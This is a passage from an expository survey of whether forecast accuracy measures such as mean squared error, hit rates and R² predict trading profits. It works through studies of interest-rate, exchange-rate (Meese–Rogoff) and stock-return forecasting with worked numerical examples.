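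$$\text{Corr}(\text{profit}, \text{squared error}) = -\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{v}}{1+v}$$

The correlation is strongest, at −0.56, when the forecasts vary as much as the price moves. It is −0.02 for a trading rule based on a 20-period moving average, which Acar writes as a forecast that varies far more than the price moves. The squared error of such a forecast is almost entirely the square of the forecast itself, which is the same whichever way the price went.

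Acar's correlations are for single trades, while Leitch and Tanner compared whole forecasting systems. But a system's profit is the sum of its trades, so hits and profits should correlate strongly over any given period. That correlation does not show that a forecaster with a good hit rate will make money later.

Acar also thought that Leitch and Tanner had gone too far in suggesting that profits might be unrelated to the size of the error. Under his assumptions, the forecast with the lowest possible expected squared error also earns the highest possible expected profit. But when every available model is imperfect, a more accurate model can earn less. Suppose that, on average, 5% of each day's price move carries over to the next day. One model assumes that 12% carries over and another that −0.5% does. By Acar's formula, these mistaken assumptions raise the MSE by 0.49% and 0.30% of the variance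 of the moves, so the second model is more accurate. But its sign is wrong, so it reverses every trade and turns the expected profit into an equal expected loss. The first model has the same expected profit as one that assumes the correct 5%.

### Counting hits fairly

In *Professional economic forecasts* (1995), Leitch and Tanner applied the hit rate to forecasts of US national output, which nobody was trading on, and concluded that professional forecasts were better than the cheaper alternatives. As in 1991, they found no systematic relationship between directional accuracy and the usual error measures. They did not measure profits this time, but relied on the link between direction and profit they had found for interest rates. The hit rates were modest. Ashiya (2006), in *Are 16-month-ahead forecasts useful?*, reports that the 42 institutions in the study were right 55% of the time about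 whether growth would speed up or slow down three quarters ahead.

Whether a 55% hit rate is good depends on how often rates rise and fall. If rates rise in 70 months out of 100, a forecaster who always predicts a rise has a hit rate of 70%. The Pesaran–Timmermann test, published in 1992, allows for this by comparing the hit rate with the rate expected by chance, given how often the forecaster predicted a rise and how often rates rose.

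Take two advisers, Steady and Nimble, who each make 100 monthly calls on whether rates will rise. Rates rise in 70 of the months.

| | Rates rose | Rates fell |
|---|---|---|
| Steady said "rise" | 63 | 27 |
| Steady said "fall" | 7 | 3 |
| Nimble said "rise" | 42 | 8 |
| Nimble said "fall" | 28 | 22 |

Steady has a hit rate of 66% and Nimble has one of 64%. Write $p_x$ for the share of "rise" forecasts, $p_y$ for the share of actual rises and $n$ for the number of calls. If the forecasts had nothing to do with the outcomes, the expected hit rate would be

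$$h^* = p_x p_y + (1-p_x)(1-p_y)$$

For Steady this is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, exactly his hit rate. For Nimble it is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50, so she has 14 more hits than chance would give her. The test divides the gap between the actual hit rate $h$ and $h^*$ by its standard error:

$$S_n = \frac{h-h^*}{\sqrt{V(h)-V(h^*)}}, \qquad V(h)=\frac{h^*(1-h^*)}{n}$$

$$V(h^*)=\frac{(2p_y-1)^2p_x(1-p_x)+(2p_x-1)^2p_y(1-p_y)}{n}+\frac{4p_xp_y(1-p_x)(1-p_y)}{n^2}$$

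For Nimble, the two variances are 0.0025 and 0.00042, the standard error is 0.0456, and $S_n$ is 3.07. A forecaster with no skill would do this well about once in a thousand tries. Steady's $S_n$ is zero. An adviser who said "rise" every month would have the highest hit rate, but her $S_n$ would be undefined because both the gap and its standard error would be zero.

The formula assumes that the calls are independent. Forecasts made each month for nine months ahead cover overlapping periods, so they tend to be right or wrong together, which makes the formula overstate the evidence of skill.

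The test can also miss real skill. Acar found that such tests have very little power when successive price moves are only slightly related. In his example, where 5% of each move carries over to the next, the best possible forecaster would have a hit rate of only 51.6%. She would need about 2,700 independent forecasts for her expected score to reach the usual 5% significance level.

Few professional forecasters predict the direction of interest rates better than chance. *Directional accuracy tests of long-term interest rate forecasts* (2003) examined one-year forecasts by the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel of economists. Ashiya reports that 11 of the 86 forecasters did better than chance at the 10% significance level, when eight or nine would be expected to do so by luck alone.

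The result can also depend on the starting point used to define direction. Ashiya studied growth forecasts that 37 Japanese institutions published each December for the fiscal year beginning the following April. When he measured direction from the current year's actual growth rate, the average hit rate was 60%, and only three institutions passed a test similar to Pesaran and Timmermann's at the 5% level. But forecasters did not yet know that rate in December. When he measured the direction of the same forecasts from each institution's own estimate of current-year growth, the average hit rate was 75% and 22 institutions passed.

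### Starting from the decision

Clive Granger and Hashem Pesaran wanted economists to start with the decision a forecast is meant to help with. In *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* (2000), they point out that meteorologists already used decision theory to evaluate forecasts, while standard textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned it. They work through a problem with two possible states of the world and two possible actions.

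Suppose a firm has to borrow in three months and locks in today's rate whenever its adviser says rates will rise. The firm loses money if it locks in and rates fall (a needless lock), or if it doesn't lock in and rates rise (a missed rise). Over 100 decisions, following Steady leads to 27 needless locks and 7 missed rises, and following Nimble leads to 8 needless locks and 28 missed rises.

If a needless lock and a missed rise each cost 1, the firm loses 34 with Steady and 36 with Nimble, but only 30 if it ignores both forecasters and always locks in. If falls in rates are typically larger than rises, so that a needless lock costs 3, the firm does best with Nimble, losing 52, compared with 88 with Steady, 90 by always locking in and 70 by never locking in. Nimble's forecasts are worth following only if a needless lock costs between about 1.3 and 5.25 times as much as a missed rise.

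Following Steady never beats the better of two fixed policies, always locking in or never locking in. Whatever the two costs are, the loss from following him is nine tenths of the loss from always locking in plus one tenth of the loss from never locking in.

The Kuipers score, which meteorologists use, would have revealed this. It is the share of rises that the adviser predicted minus the share of falls that she wrongly called rises. Steady scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 and Nimble scores 0.60 − 0.27 = 0.33. Granger and Pesaran showed how the Kuipers score relates to market-timing tests used in finance. In the Pesaran–Timmermann test, the gap between the actual hit rate and the chance rate equals $2p_y(1-p_y)$ times the Kuipers score, which for Nimble is 0.42 × 0.33 = 0.14. A good score on either measure means that at least one user, though not necessarily every user, could benefit from the forecasts.

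Both measures still give a directional call the same weight whether the move is small or large. *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts* recommends a score that accounts for both the size and the direction of the move, building on a loss function by Granger, Pesaran and Skouras. As with the threshold loss, a few wild forecasts do not dominate this score.

### How far the 1991 result carries

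Leitch and Tanner's article drew a published comment from Robert Fildes (1992) and a direct challenge from Roy Batchelor. Chan reports that Batchelor, in work from 1993 and 1998, found that forecasters with lower RMSE generally earned higher profits. Batchelor suggested that Leitch and Tanner had compared too few forecasts, and that including a survey average and a no-change forecast had affected their result. This is plausible because averaging cancels out individual mistakes and a no-change forecast never overshoots, so both tend to have small errors even though they are little use to a trader. With only seven forecasting systems in the comparison, those two could hide a relationship between accuracy and profit among the others.

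Batchelor did not think accuracy was always a reliable guide, though. In *Accuracy versus Profitability* (2011), he gave examples from financial forecasting in which accuracy and monetary value moved in opposite directions, and argued that the same could happen with sales forecasts.

Chan's own test, on trades from 1986 to 1992, does not provide reliable evidence on profits, because one of the calculations appears to have a reversed sign. The no-change forecast had a smaller error than a survey of professionals and also earned more, which would support Batchelor's earlier finding. It earned an average of 314 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per trade over one-month holding periods, against 107 for the survey. But when Chan used options to build positions equivalent to futures, which should have earned about the same, almost every profit became a loss of similar size. For example,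 a gain of 438 basis points became a loss of 398.

In 1995, Norman Swanson and Halbert White compared interest-rate models by mean squared error, directional accuracy and trading profit. According to Acar, White had already argued that people building trading rules should judge them by dollars gained and lost rather than by squared error. Swanson and White found that the gap between forward rates, which the market sets today for future loans, and current rates helped predict whether rates would rise or fall. They also found that a standard statistical criterion for choosing models by their fit to past data was a poor guide to how well they forecast short-term rates on new data.

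In currency markets, *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading* (2015) also found that profits were more closely related to getting the direction right than to the size of the error, although a correct direction was neither necessary nor sufficient for a profitable trade.

Dorfman and McIntosh estimated how much forecasts with a given hit rate are worth to different users. They simulated a year of daily trading in one corn or soybean futures contract 5,000 times, using 1988 prices and artificial forecasts with a chosen hit rate. They measured the value of the forecasts by the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum a trader would find as attractive as the risky profit. For a fairly cautious trader, forecasts with a 60% hit rate were worth about $2,300 in corn and $17,600 in soybeans. At 55%, they were worth about $5,200 in soybeans, but in corn the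 trader would have lost money after trading costs.

The value of the forecasts also depends on how much she trades and how averse she is to risk. Based on the soybean figures, a 60% hit rate would earn about $18,800 a year per contract, with a standard deviation of about $11,100. Expected profit grows in proportion to the number of contracts, but variance grows with the square of that number. At 16 contracts, the cautious trader would be better off not trading, while a trader 20 times less averse to risk would value the same forecasts at about $285,000.

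They also tested real forecasts of hog prices from an economic model, a time-series model and university experts. Each quarter from 1977 to 1992, a trader followed whichever source had done best over the previous four quarters. She earned an average of $341 per quarter when she judged the sources by MSE, $669 when she judged them by past profit, and between $669 and $911 when she judged them by certainty equivalent, depending on how much she disliked risk.

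Dorfman and McIntosh's evidence is too weak to show that MSE was far inferior for this purpose, as they concluded. Profits had a standard deviation of at least $2,000, so each average over 64 quarters is uncertain by about $250 or more. The $328 gap between choosing by MSE and choosing by past profit could easily be luck.

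## Currency forecasts against a no-change forecast

Firms that trade abroad can buy exchange-rate forecasts or assume for free that the rate will not change. *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) found that the leading economic models predicted the dollar no more accurately than assuming no change. Economists call the no-change forecast the random walk and the finding the Meese–Rogoff puzzle.

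### The 1983 comparison

Meese and Rogoff studied the dollar's rate against the pound, the German mark, the yen and a weighted average of major currencies. Their three economic models are versions of one equation:

$$s = a_0 + a_1(m-m^*) + a_2(g-g^*) + a_3(r-r^*) + a_4(\pi-\pi^*) + a_5T + a_6T^* + u$$

Here $s$ is the logarithm of the dollar price of the foreign currency, $m$ and $g$ are the logarithms of the money supply and real income, $r$ is the short-term interest rate, $\pi$ is expected long-run inflation, $T$ is the accumulated trade balance and $u$ is an error. Stars denote foreign values. In theory $a_1$ is 1, so if the US money supply doubles relative to Germany's, a mark should cost twice as many dollars. The flexible-price model leaves out inflation and trade. The sticky-price model adds inflation, because prices may adjust slowly, and the Hooper–Morton model adds both.

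The monthly data ran from March 1973, when major currencies began to float, to June 1981. Meese and Rogoff fitted each model to the data up to November 1976 and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead, then added the next month's data and repeated the process. They also gave the economic models a large advantage by supplying the actual future money supplies and interest rates, which a real forecaster would have had to predict.

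The models were still less accurate than the no-change forecast. The table shows root mean squared errors, roughly in percent, for a variant that uses price levels instead of money supplies.

| Dollar against | Months ahead | No change | Flexible-price | Sticky-price | Hooper–Morton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.78 | 3.68 |
| Mark | 12 | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Yen | 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
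| Yen | 12 | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Pound | 1 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.78 | 2.94 |
| Pound | 12 | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |

Mean absolute error gave virtually the same rankings. Models that used only past exchange rates did no better, nor did a larger statistical model that let every variable affect every other. A few variants beat the no-change forecast for one currency at one horizon. Some averages of two forecasts beat it at one month, but no pair did so for more than one exchange rate.

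The economists Imad Moosa and Kelly Burns, in *Demystifying the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle* (2014), criticise the study for not testing whether the differences in error could be due to chance. They point out that an error of 3.45% is not clearly better than one of 3.5%. Such a test would be needed to show that the no-change forecast was significantly better than the models. But Meese and Rogoff claimed only that the models were not significantly better than no change, and a model with a larger error cannot be significantly better.

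### Why "no change" is hard to beat

Let $y$ be the percentage change in the exchange rate and $x$ the change a model predicts. The no-change forecast has an MSE equal to the mean of $y^2$. By the expansion used for Near and Far, the model has a lower MSE only if

$$\frac{\text{mean}(xy)}{\text{mean}(x^2)} > \frac{1}{2}$$

The left side is the average move in the predicted direction per point of predicted move. A model that usually gets the direction right will therefore still lose to a no-change forecast if it exaggerates the moves more than twofold.

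Suppose a currency moves up or down by 3% each month and a model calls the direction correctly 60% of the time. If the model always predicts a move of 2%, its MSE is 9 − 2.4 + 4 = 10.6, compared with 9 for the no-change forecast. A trader who followed its direction would gain 3% in six months out of ten and lose 3% in the other four, an average gain of 0.6% a month before costs. The model would have a lower MSE than the no-change forecast only if it predicted moves smaller than 1.2%. Even with the best size, 0.6%, its root mean squared error would be 2.94 compared with 3, an improvement that is easy to miss in a few years of data.

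Estimating a model from limited data makes its predictions noisier. In a textbook regression, estimating $K$ coefficients from $n$ observations raises the expected squared error by about $K/n$ of the variance of the unpredictable part. The equation above has seven coefficients, and the first forecasts used 45 months of data, so the increase would be about 16%. This is a rough guide, since the models were not textbook regressions. The no-change forecast avoids this added error because it has no coefficients to estimate.

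Estimation error can't be the whole explanation, however. In *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, also from 1983, Meese and Rogoff took the coefficients from economic theory and earlier research instead of estimating them. The models were still less accurate than the no-change forecast over a wide range of coefficients, although the gap narrowed as the horizon approached twelve months.

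Moosa argues that the result should not have puzzled anyone. His simulations in *Why is it so difficult to outperform the random walk* show that as the exchange rate becomes more volatile, a model's root mean squared error rises faster than that of the no-change forecast. The $K/n$ rule suggests that this happens because the penalty is a fixed fraction of the variance, so it grows with volatility. But Moosa and Burns go too far when they say that the no-change forecast will always have a very small error. Its error for the yen over twelve months was 18%, and Meese and Rogoff themselves wrote that it does not predict well.

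### A forecast without a direction

A no-change forecast gives a trader no reason to buy or sell at today's rate, so it is easy to beat on direction. Its hit rate is zero if "no change" counts as a wrong call, and its profit is zero because it leads to no trades. A model beats it on profit if trading on the model's forecasts makes any money, as trading on coin tosses would about half the time before costs.

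A no-change forecast gives a direction when a trader compares it with the forward rate, the price agreed today for exchanging currencies later. Suppose a foreign currency costs $1.00 and one-year interest is 5% abroad and 1% in the United States. The forward price is about 1.01/1.05, or $0.962, since otherwise banks could make a riskless profit by borrowing in one currency and lending in the other. The no-change forecast of $1.00 is above that price, so a trader who trusts it would buy the currency forward. If the rate stays at $1.00, she makes about 3.8 cents per unit.

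The carry trade means borrowing where interest rates are low and lending where they are high. *Forecasting Currency Excess Returns* (2007) tested whether the gap between forward and current exchange rates predicts currency returns above the interest cost. The gap did not predict these returns when judged by squared error, but it did predict their direction, and trading on it produced statistically significant profits.

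### Judging the models by direction

*The performance of exchange rate forecasting models* (1991) tested four models of the Canadian dollar and the German mark from November 1976 to August 1984. It used a regression test of market timing, similar in purpose to the Pesaran–Timmermann test, and two rules for turning forecasts into decisions. For the Canadian dollar, two models showed significant timing ability one month ahead, and another showed it three months ahead under one rule. For the mark, one model showed it three and six months ahead under both rules, and another showed it three months ahead under one rule. No model showed it for both currencies at the same horizon, so a firm could not have relied on the results for one currency to choose a model for the other.

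Moosa and Burns (2014), in *A reappraisal of the Meese–Rogoff puzzle*, used the same exchange rates, periods and estimation methods as Meese and Rogoff. The no-change forecast still had a lower root mean squared error than the models, even when the models' coefficients could change over time. The models did better on direction, on profit and on a score that combines direction with the size of the error. In *The unbeatable random walk in exchange rate forecasting*, Moosa and Burns report that the standard monetary model beats the no-change forecast on direction and profit, whatever its specification, estimation method or horizon.

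These wins are weaker than they sound because the no-change forecast never predicts a rise or fall from today's rate. The profits may also be misleading because Meese and Rogoff's procedure gives the models future money supplies and interest rates, which no trader could have had. If Moosa and Burns kept that part of the procedure, their profits show that the models explain exchange rates to some extent, but not that anyone could have earned the money.

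Moosa's comparisons across currencies are more informative because they show which score is more closely related to profit and don't depend on comparison with the no-change forecast. *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading* applied three models to 45 currency pairs: a monetary model, one based on relative price levels and one based only on past exchange rates. It found that profit is more closely related to directional accuracy than to forecast error. This finding is based on many currencies, but much of the link between direction and profit is the near-arithmetic one that Acar described.

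### The euro-dollar rate, 2010–2013

*Forecasting errors, directional accuracy and profitability of currency trading* (Costantini, Crespo Cuaresma and Hlouskova, 2016) compares the models with benchmarks that do involve trading. It uses monthly data from January 1980 and tests forecasts for the 48 months from January 2010 to December 2013. It covers 12 types of model and 13 ways of combining their forecasts, each with two sets of variables. One set contains money supplies, output and interest rates. The other replaces money and output with leading indicators and share prices, to capture capital flows.

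The traders in Costantini and colleagues' study bought when the forecast was above today's rate and sold when it was below. For comparison, the researchers calculated the returns from buying and holding, from the carry trade, and from several rules based on past prices. They compared the forecasts' accuracy on direction with that of a no-change forecast plus a trend, because a no-change forecast alone doesn't predict a direction.

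The best method used principal components, which compress many similar forecasts into a few common factors, and weighted those factors by how well they had predicted the rate since 2007. Its six-month forecasts did well on both error and direction. With monetary variables, its MSE was 4% below that of the no-change forecast and its hit rate was 73%. With capital-flow variables, its MSE was 11% below and its hit rate was 75%. Trading on these forecasts earned 6.6% and 6.9% a year, respectively, against 4.1% for the best comparison rule, the carry trade.

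At twelve months the scores disagreed. The table shows some of the results with monetary variables.

| Twelve-month forecast | MSE (no change = 1) | Hit rate | Share of movement called correctly | Return per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 1.06 | 73% | 83% | +4.4% |
| Bayesian model | 1.15 | 40% | 33% | −2.3% |
| Average of all models | 1.56 | 33% | 36% | −1.8% |
| Autoregression with 12 lags | 2.66 | 50% | 65% | +1.9% |
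| Weights fitted by least squares | 42.7 | 52% | 58% | +1.1% |

The least-squares combination had an MSE more than 40 times that of the no-change forecast and still made money, much as Far did. The Bayesian model had an MSE fairly close to that of the no-change forecast and lost money. A high MSE did not always go with a profit, though. Another combination, which strongly favoured models with good past hit rates, had three times the MSE of the no-change forecast, got the direction right only 25% of the time and lost 3.3% a year.

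The fourth column explains the returns better than the hit rate does because it weights each month by the size of the move. A correct call earns the move and a wrong one loses it, so if $D$ is the share of movement called correctly, the average return is $2D-1$ times the average size of the moves. The autoregression got only half its calls right, but those calls accounted for 65% of the movement. The moves averaged about 6.6%, so it earned 0.3 × 6.6%, or about 2%.

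The average of all models was right about direction only a third of the time, while the principal-components method, using the same models, was right almost three quarters of the time, possibly because its weights can be negative. If the models had been predicting the wrong direction since 2007, the method could have reversed their forecasts, as Near's customer should have done.

The principal-components method had unremarkable hit rates of 46% and 54% one month ahead. Santamaria (2012), in *Evaluating the predictiveness and profitability of foreign exchange forecasting models*, also found that a model of the euro-dollar rate's fair value was more accurate than a forecasting model but no better at predicting direction.

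### Could a trader have kept the profits?

Costantini and colleagues left out trading costs, which would matter little to a trader who holds a position for a year. If buying and later selling cost 0.1% of the sum traded, she would lose 0.1 points of her 4.4% return. A trader who opened a new position every month would lose 1.2 points a year, more than the 1.1% return from trading on the principal-components method's one-month-ahead forecasts with monetary variables.

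Costantini and colleagues also left out interest. They counted only the move in the exchange rate, even for a second strategy in which traders compared their forecasts with the forward rate. As CFA Institute's *Tactical Currency Allocation* explains, a currency trader profits from the move relative to the forward rate, which reflects the difference in interest rates. Leaving out interest puts the carry trade at a disadvantage, since its purpose is to earn that difference. Both interest rates were low for most of 2010–2013, so including interest would probably change the results only slightly, but it would narrow the gap between the best forecast and its main rival at six months.

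Risk is a bigger problem. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. Costantini and colleagues did not subtract a risk-free rate, because their investor's alternative was to take no position. The principal-components method had Sharpe ratios of about 0.6 to 0.7 at six and twelve months, compared with 0.3 for the best comparison rules. Currency traders may want a ratio of at least 1. An annual Sharpe ratio measured over four years also has a standard error of about 0.5, so a ratio of 0.67 is only about 1.3 standard errors above zero.

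Some of the return may also be payment for bearing risks that other investors want to avoid. Using data as they were available at the time, Bartram, Djuranovik and colleagues found in *Mispricing and Risk Premia in Currency Markets* that mispricing accounts for part of the predictability of currency returns.

The best of many methods can look good by luck. If 25 people each predicted a currency's direction by tossing a coin every month for 48 months, the best of them would be right about 64% of the time. Twelve-month forecasts increase this risk because those made in neighbouring months overlap by eleven months. In the extreme case, the 48 forecasts amount to four independent ones, and the chance that at least one of the 25 people would get all four right is 80%. These examples overstate the risk for real models, which share data and resemble each other more than coin tosses do.

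Costantini and colleagues corrected for the search with a test that repeatedly draws new samples from the 48 months to see how large a lead the best method would have by luck. After this correction, the principal-components method was still significantly better on direction at both six and twelve months, at the 5% level. None of the differences in squared or absolute error was significant. The evidence on returns was weaker, as only the strategy that used the forward rate beat the best comparison rule, and only at the 10% level.

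Even those results probably overstate the evidence. The test draws runs of consecutive months to preserve the links between neighbouring months, but with the chosen setting a run averages little more than one month, or two in an additional check. That is far too short for forecasts that overlap by eleven months, so the test treats them as almost independent.

Profits found by a search also tend to fade. In *Technical trading rule profitability in currencies*, Hutchinson, Kyziropoulos and colleagues found that trading rules based on past prices became significantly less effective over time. The average Sharpe ratio was 0.66 in the first period they studied and lower later.

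The euro-dollar profits are therefore too uncertain for a trader to count on, although the hit rates at six and twelve months are promising enough to test on later data. When Costantini and colleagues left the financial crisis out of their data, the combined forecasts did significantly worse, especially on trading returns. The researchers suggest that the turbulence of the crisis helped the models learn how the economy affects the exchange rate. The result could equally mean that the profits depended on one unusual episode.

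## Stock-market returns: low or negative R² and profitable timing

Economists who forecast the stock market, like those who forecast currencies, struggle to beat a simple forecast. They usually forecast the excess return, which is the market's return minus the return on Treasury bills, and the simple forecast is the average excess return so far. Unlike a no-change forecast of a currency, this average implies a position, because stocks have returned more than bills on average and an investor who relies on it would always hold stocks.

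In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2008), Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal tested variables that earlier researchers had proposed as predictors, such as dividend yields, interest rates and inflation. Out of sample, most of them predicted returns less accurately than the historical average did. Welch and Goyal concluded that the models "would not have helped an investor with access only to available information" to time the market by holding more stocks before good months and fewer before bad ones.

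### What a small R² is worth

John Campbell and Samuel Thompson replied in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (2008) that a tiny R² can still be valuable, and that the right comparison is with the market's squared Sharpe ratio. Suppose that the excess return in a month is

$$r = \mu + x + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the long-run average, $x$ is a predictable part that averages zero and $\varepsilon$ is noise. R² is then the share of the variance of $r$ that comes from $x$. Let $S$ be the monthly Sharpe ratio of simply holding the market, which is $\mu$ divided by the standard deviation of $r$.

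The mean-variance investor holds her expected return divided by $\gamma$ times the variance. If she ignores $x$, she earns an average excess return of $S^2/\gamma$. If she knows $x$ each month and adjusts her holding, she earns

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{S^2+R^2}{1-R^2}$$

Her return is higher by the fraction

$$\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}\cdot\frac{1+S^2}{S^2} \approx \frac{R^2}{S^2}$$

An annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4 is about 0.115 a month, and its square is 1.33%. A monthly R² of 0.5% looks negligible next to 100%, but it is more than a third of that squared Sharpe ratio. By the full formula, a forecast with this R² raises the investor's average excess return by 38%, from 5.3% to 7.4% a year with risk aversion $\gamma = 3$.

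She also takes more risk. The variance of her portfolio rises by about 38% too, so the standard deviation rises by 18% and her Sharpe ratio goes from 0.40 to about 0.47. The calculation assumes that she knows $x$ exactly and can borrow to buy more stocks when $x$ is high. An investor who has to estimate $x$ from past data will gain less, and may do worse than if she had ignored $x$.

Campbell and Thompson also found that many of the regressions beat the historical average under mild restrictions, such as replacing negative forecasts with zero. An investor who believes that stocks never have a negative expected excess return would not have acted on a negative forecast anyway.

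### From hit rate to R²

*A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy* (Zhang, 2026) works out the R² to expect from a given hit rate. Zhang writes each price change $y$ as a direction, up or down, times a size $\sigma z$, where $\sigma$ is the volatility the forecaster expects and $z$ is a non-negative random number. The forecaster's call $D$ is +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall, and is right with probability $p$.

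The derivation needs two assumptions. The chance of a correct call must be the same for large and small moves, and $z$ must be unrelated to anything known in advance. The average outcome after a call is then

$$D\,\sigma\,E[z]\,\big(p-(1-p)\big) = D\,\sigma\,E[z]\,(2p-1)$$

This average is also the forecast with the lowest expected squared error. Its errors are uncorrelated with the forecast itself, so its R² against a no-change forecast is the mean square of the forecast divided by the mean square of the outcome. The volatility cancels and leaves

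$$R^2 = \kappa\,(2p-1)^2, \qquad \kappa = \frac{(E[z])^2}{E[z^2]}$$

The number $\kappa$ depends on how uneven the moves are. It equals 1 if every move has the same size relative to its volatility. This was the case in the currency example with moves of 3%, where a hit rate of 60% gave an R² of at most 4%. It is about 0.64 for a normal distribution and lower when occasional moves are very large. From daily prices, Zhang estimated 0.55 for the S&P 500 and 0.48 for the Dow Jones index.

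The table applies the formula with $\kappa = 0.55$. Multiplying the best forecasts by $k$ multiplies their R² by $2k-k^2$, which gives the R² with forecasts three times too large. The last two columns give the annual Sharpe ratio, before costs, of a trader who follows the calls and takes smaller positions when volatility is higher.

| Hit rate | Best possible R² | R² if forecasts are three times too large | Sharpe ratio, monthly calls | Sharpe ratio, daily calls |
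|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.09% | −0.26% | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 55% | 0.55% | −1.65% | 0.26 | 1.18 |
| 60% | 2.2% | −6.6% | 0.52 | 2.38 |

A hit rate of 55% allows an R² of only 0.55%, yet a trader with that hit rate on daily forecasts would have a Sharpe ratio about three times the stock market's. Trading costs could remove much of this advantage for someone who changes position every few days.

Estimation noise can easily outweigh an R² of 0.55%. By the $K/n$ rule used for the currency models, a monthly regression with 15 predictors and a constant would need about 2,900 months of data, or 240 years, before its expected R² rose above zero. We should therefore expect a negative R² from a regression like this even if the predictors have some value.

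Zhang checked the formula by generating artificial calls for the last fifth of each index's price history, with hit rates from 50% to 100%. When he used a badly chosen fixed scale, R² was often negative at modest hit rates. It was sometimes negative even with the best scale, because the correct calls happened to fall on quiet days. When he made the forecasts larger on days when the call would turn out right, R² was far above the value the formula gave, but no forecaster could do this without knowing the outcome.

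Real forecasters, however, can be surer on some days than on others. Suppose one is right 60% of the time on half of all days and has no idea on the rest. Her overall hit rate is 55%, but if she forecasts no change on the days she has no idea, her R² is 1.1%, twice what the formula gives. The formula is a benchmark for a forecaster with constant skill, and R² can exceed it when skill varies.

A 55% hit rate is less impressive for the stock market than for a currency. If the market has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4 and normally distributed returns, it beats Treasury bills in about 55% of months, so someone who predicts this every month will have the same hit rate.

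### Twelve thousand features and twelve months of data

The boldest claim that R² is a poor guide to profit comes from Kelly, Malamud and Zhou in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2022, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024). They argue that Welch and Goyal drew a conclusion about profit from R² without looking at trading returns, and that very large models could time the market with the same predictors.

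Kelly, Malamud and Zhou forecast the monthly return on an index of US stocks from 1926 to 2020, using 14 of Welch and Goyal's predictors and the previous month's return. They first divided each return by the market's recent volatility. To build a large model from these 15 predictors, they multiplied each one by a random weight, added up the results, and took the sine and cosine of the total. This gave two new variables, or features, and they repeated the step with new weights to make up to 12,000. They then regressed returns on the features over the latest 12, 60 or 120 months and used the fitted model to forecast the next month's return. The trader's position each month equalled the forecast, as for the proportional trader described earlier.

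A regression with 12,000 coefficients and 12 observations fits the past perfectly in infinitely many ways. The method uses the solution with the smallest coefficients. Adding features widens the range of possible solutions, so the smallest coefficients get even smaller and the forecasts become less extreme. Errors are largest when there are about as many features as observations. A ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients, shrinks the forecasts further.

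The table compares the large model with ordinary linear regressions on the 15 predictors. The information ratio is the average return that a trader could not have earned from a fixed holding of the market, divided by the standard deviation of that part of the return.

| Months of data | Model | R² | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Linear, almost no penalty | −9,764% | −0.11 | −0.16 |
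| 12 | Linear, heavy penalty | −3.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 12,000 features, heavy penalty | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 60 | Linear, almost no penalty | −96.6% | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| 60 | Linear, heavy penalty | −0.5% | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 12,000 features, heavy penalty | 0.5% | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 120 | Linear, almost no penalty | −26.6% | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 120 | Linear, heavy penalty | 0.1% | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 120 | 12,000 features, heavy penalty | 0.3% | 0.41 | 0.24 |

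The linear model trained on 12 months of data with a heavy penalty is the clearest case of a profitable model with a negative R². Its squared error was 3.8% higher than the baseline's, but its Sharpe ratio was almost the same as that of the large model, which had a positive R².

Kelly and colleagues explain this with the expansion of squared error used for Near and Far. They interpret the $xy$ term as the profit from timing and the $x^2$ term as the size of the trader's positions. Multiplying every forecast by the same positive number changes the R² but not the Sharpe ratio. If the best forecasts have an R² of 0.5%, forecasts ten times as large have an R² of −40% and the same Sharpe ratio.

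The same algebra gives the best R² that rescaling the forecasts could achieve. Measured against a forecast of zero, it is roughly the squared monthly Sharpe ratio if the size of the forecasts is unrelated to the size of the returns. For the linear model with 12 months of data, that is 0.46²/12, or about 1.8%. Multiplying that model's forecasts by about 0.36 would have raised its R² from −3.8% to +1.8%.

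Rescaling can't help when the errors in scale vary from month to month. The linear model with almost no penalty had a squared error 99 times the baseline's, and a trader who followed it lost money. MSE is still the right score for a mean-variance investor who uses forecasts without adjusting them, as it was with Far's forecasts.

The Sharpe ratios look less impressive next to the market's own, which was 0.51 from 1931 to 2020. The large model's strategy was useful only as an addition to holding stocks. Its information ratio was 0.31, so the best mix of the two, chosen in hindsight, would have had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.60.

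In their theory, Kelly and colleagues define R² against a forecast of zero. On that definition, a constant forecast equal to the market's average return over the whole period would have had an R² of about 2.1%, despite having no timing ability. If they calculated the large model's R² of 0.6% in the same way, it is not evidence that the model predicted changes in returns.

Kelly and colleagues call the trading positions remarkable. The large model rarely bet against the market, although nothing in the method prevented it, and it cut its positions before 14 of 15 recessions. But average returns from 1975 onwards were about half as large as before.

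### Where the profits came from

Twelve months of data are probably too few to work out how 15 predictors relate to stock returns, because the predictors change slowly and the returns are very noisy. Nagel (2025) argues in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* that the large model didn't learn these relationships. When a regression has more features than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the past returns it was fitted to. The weight on each month depends on how similar its predictors were to today's.

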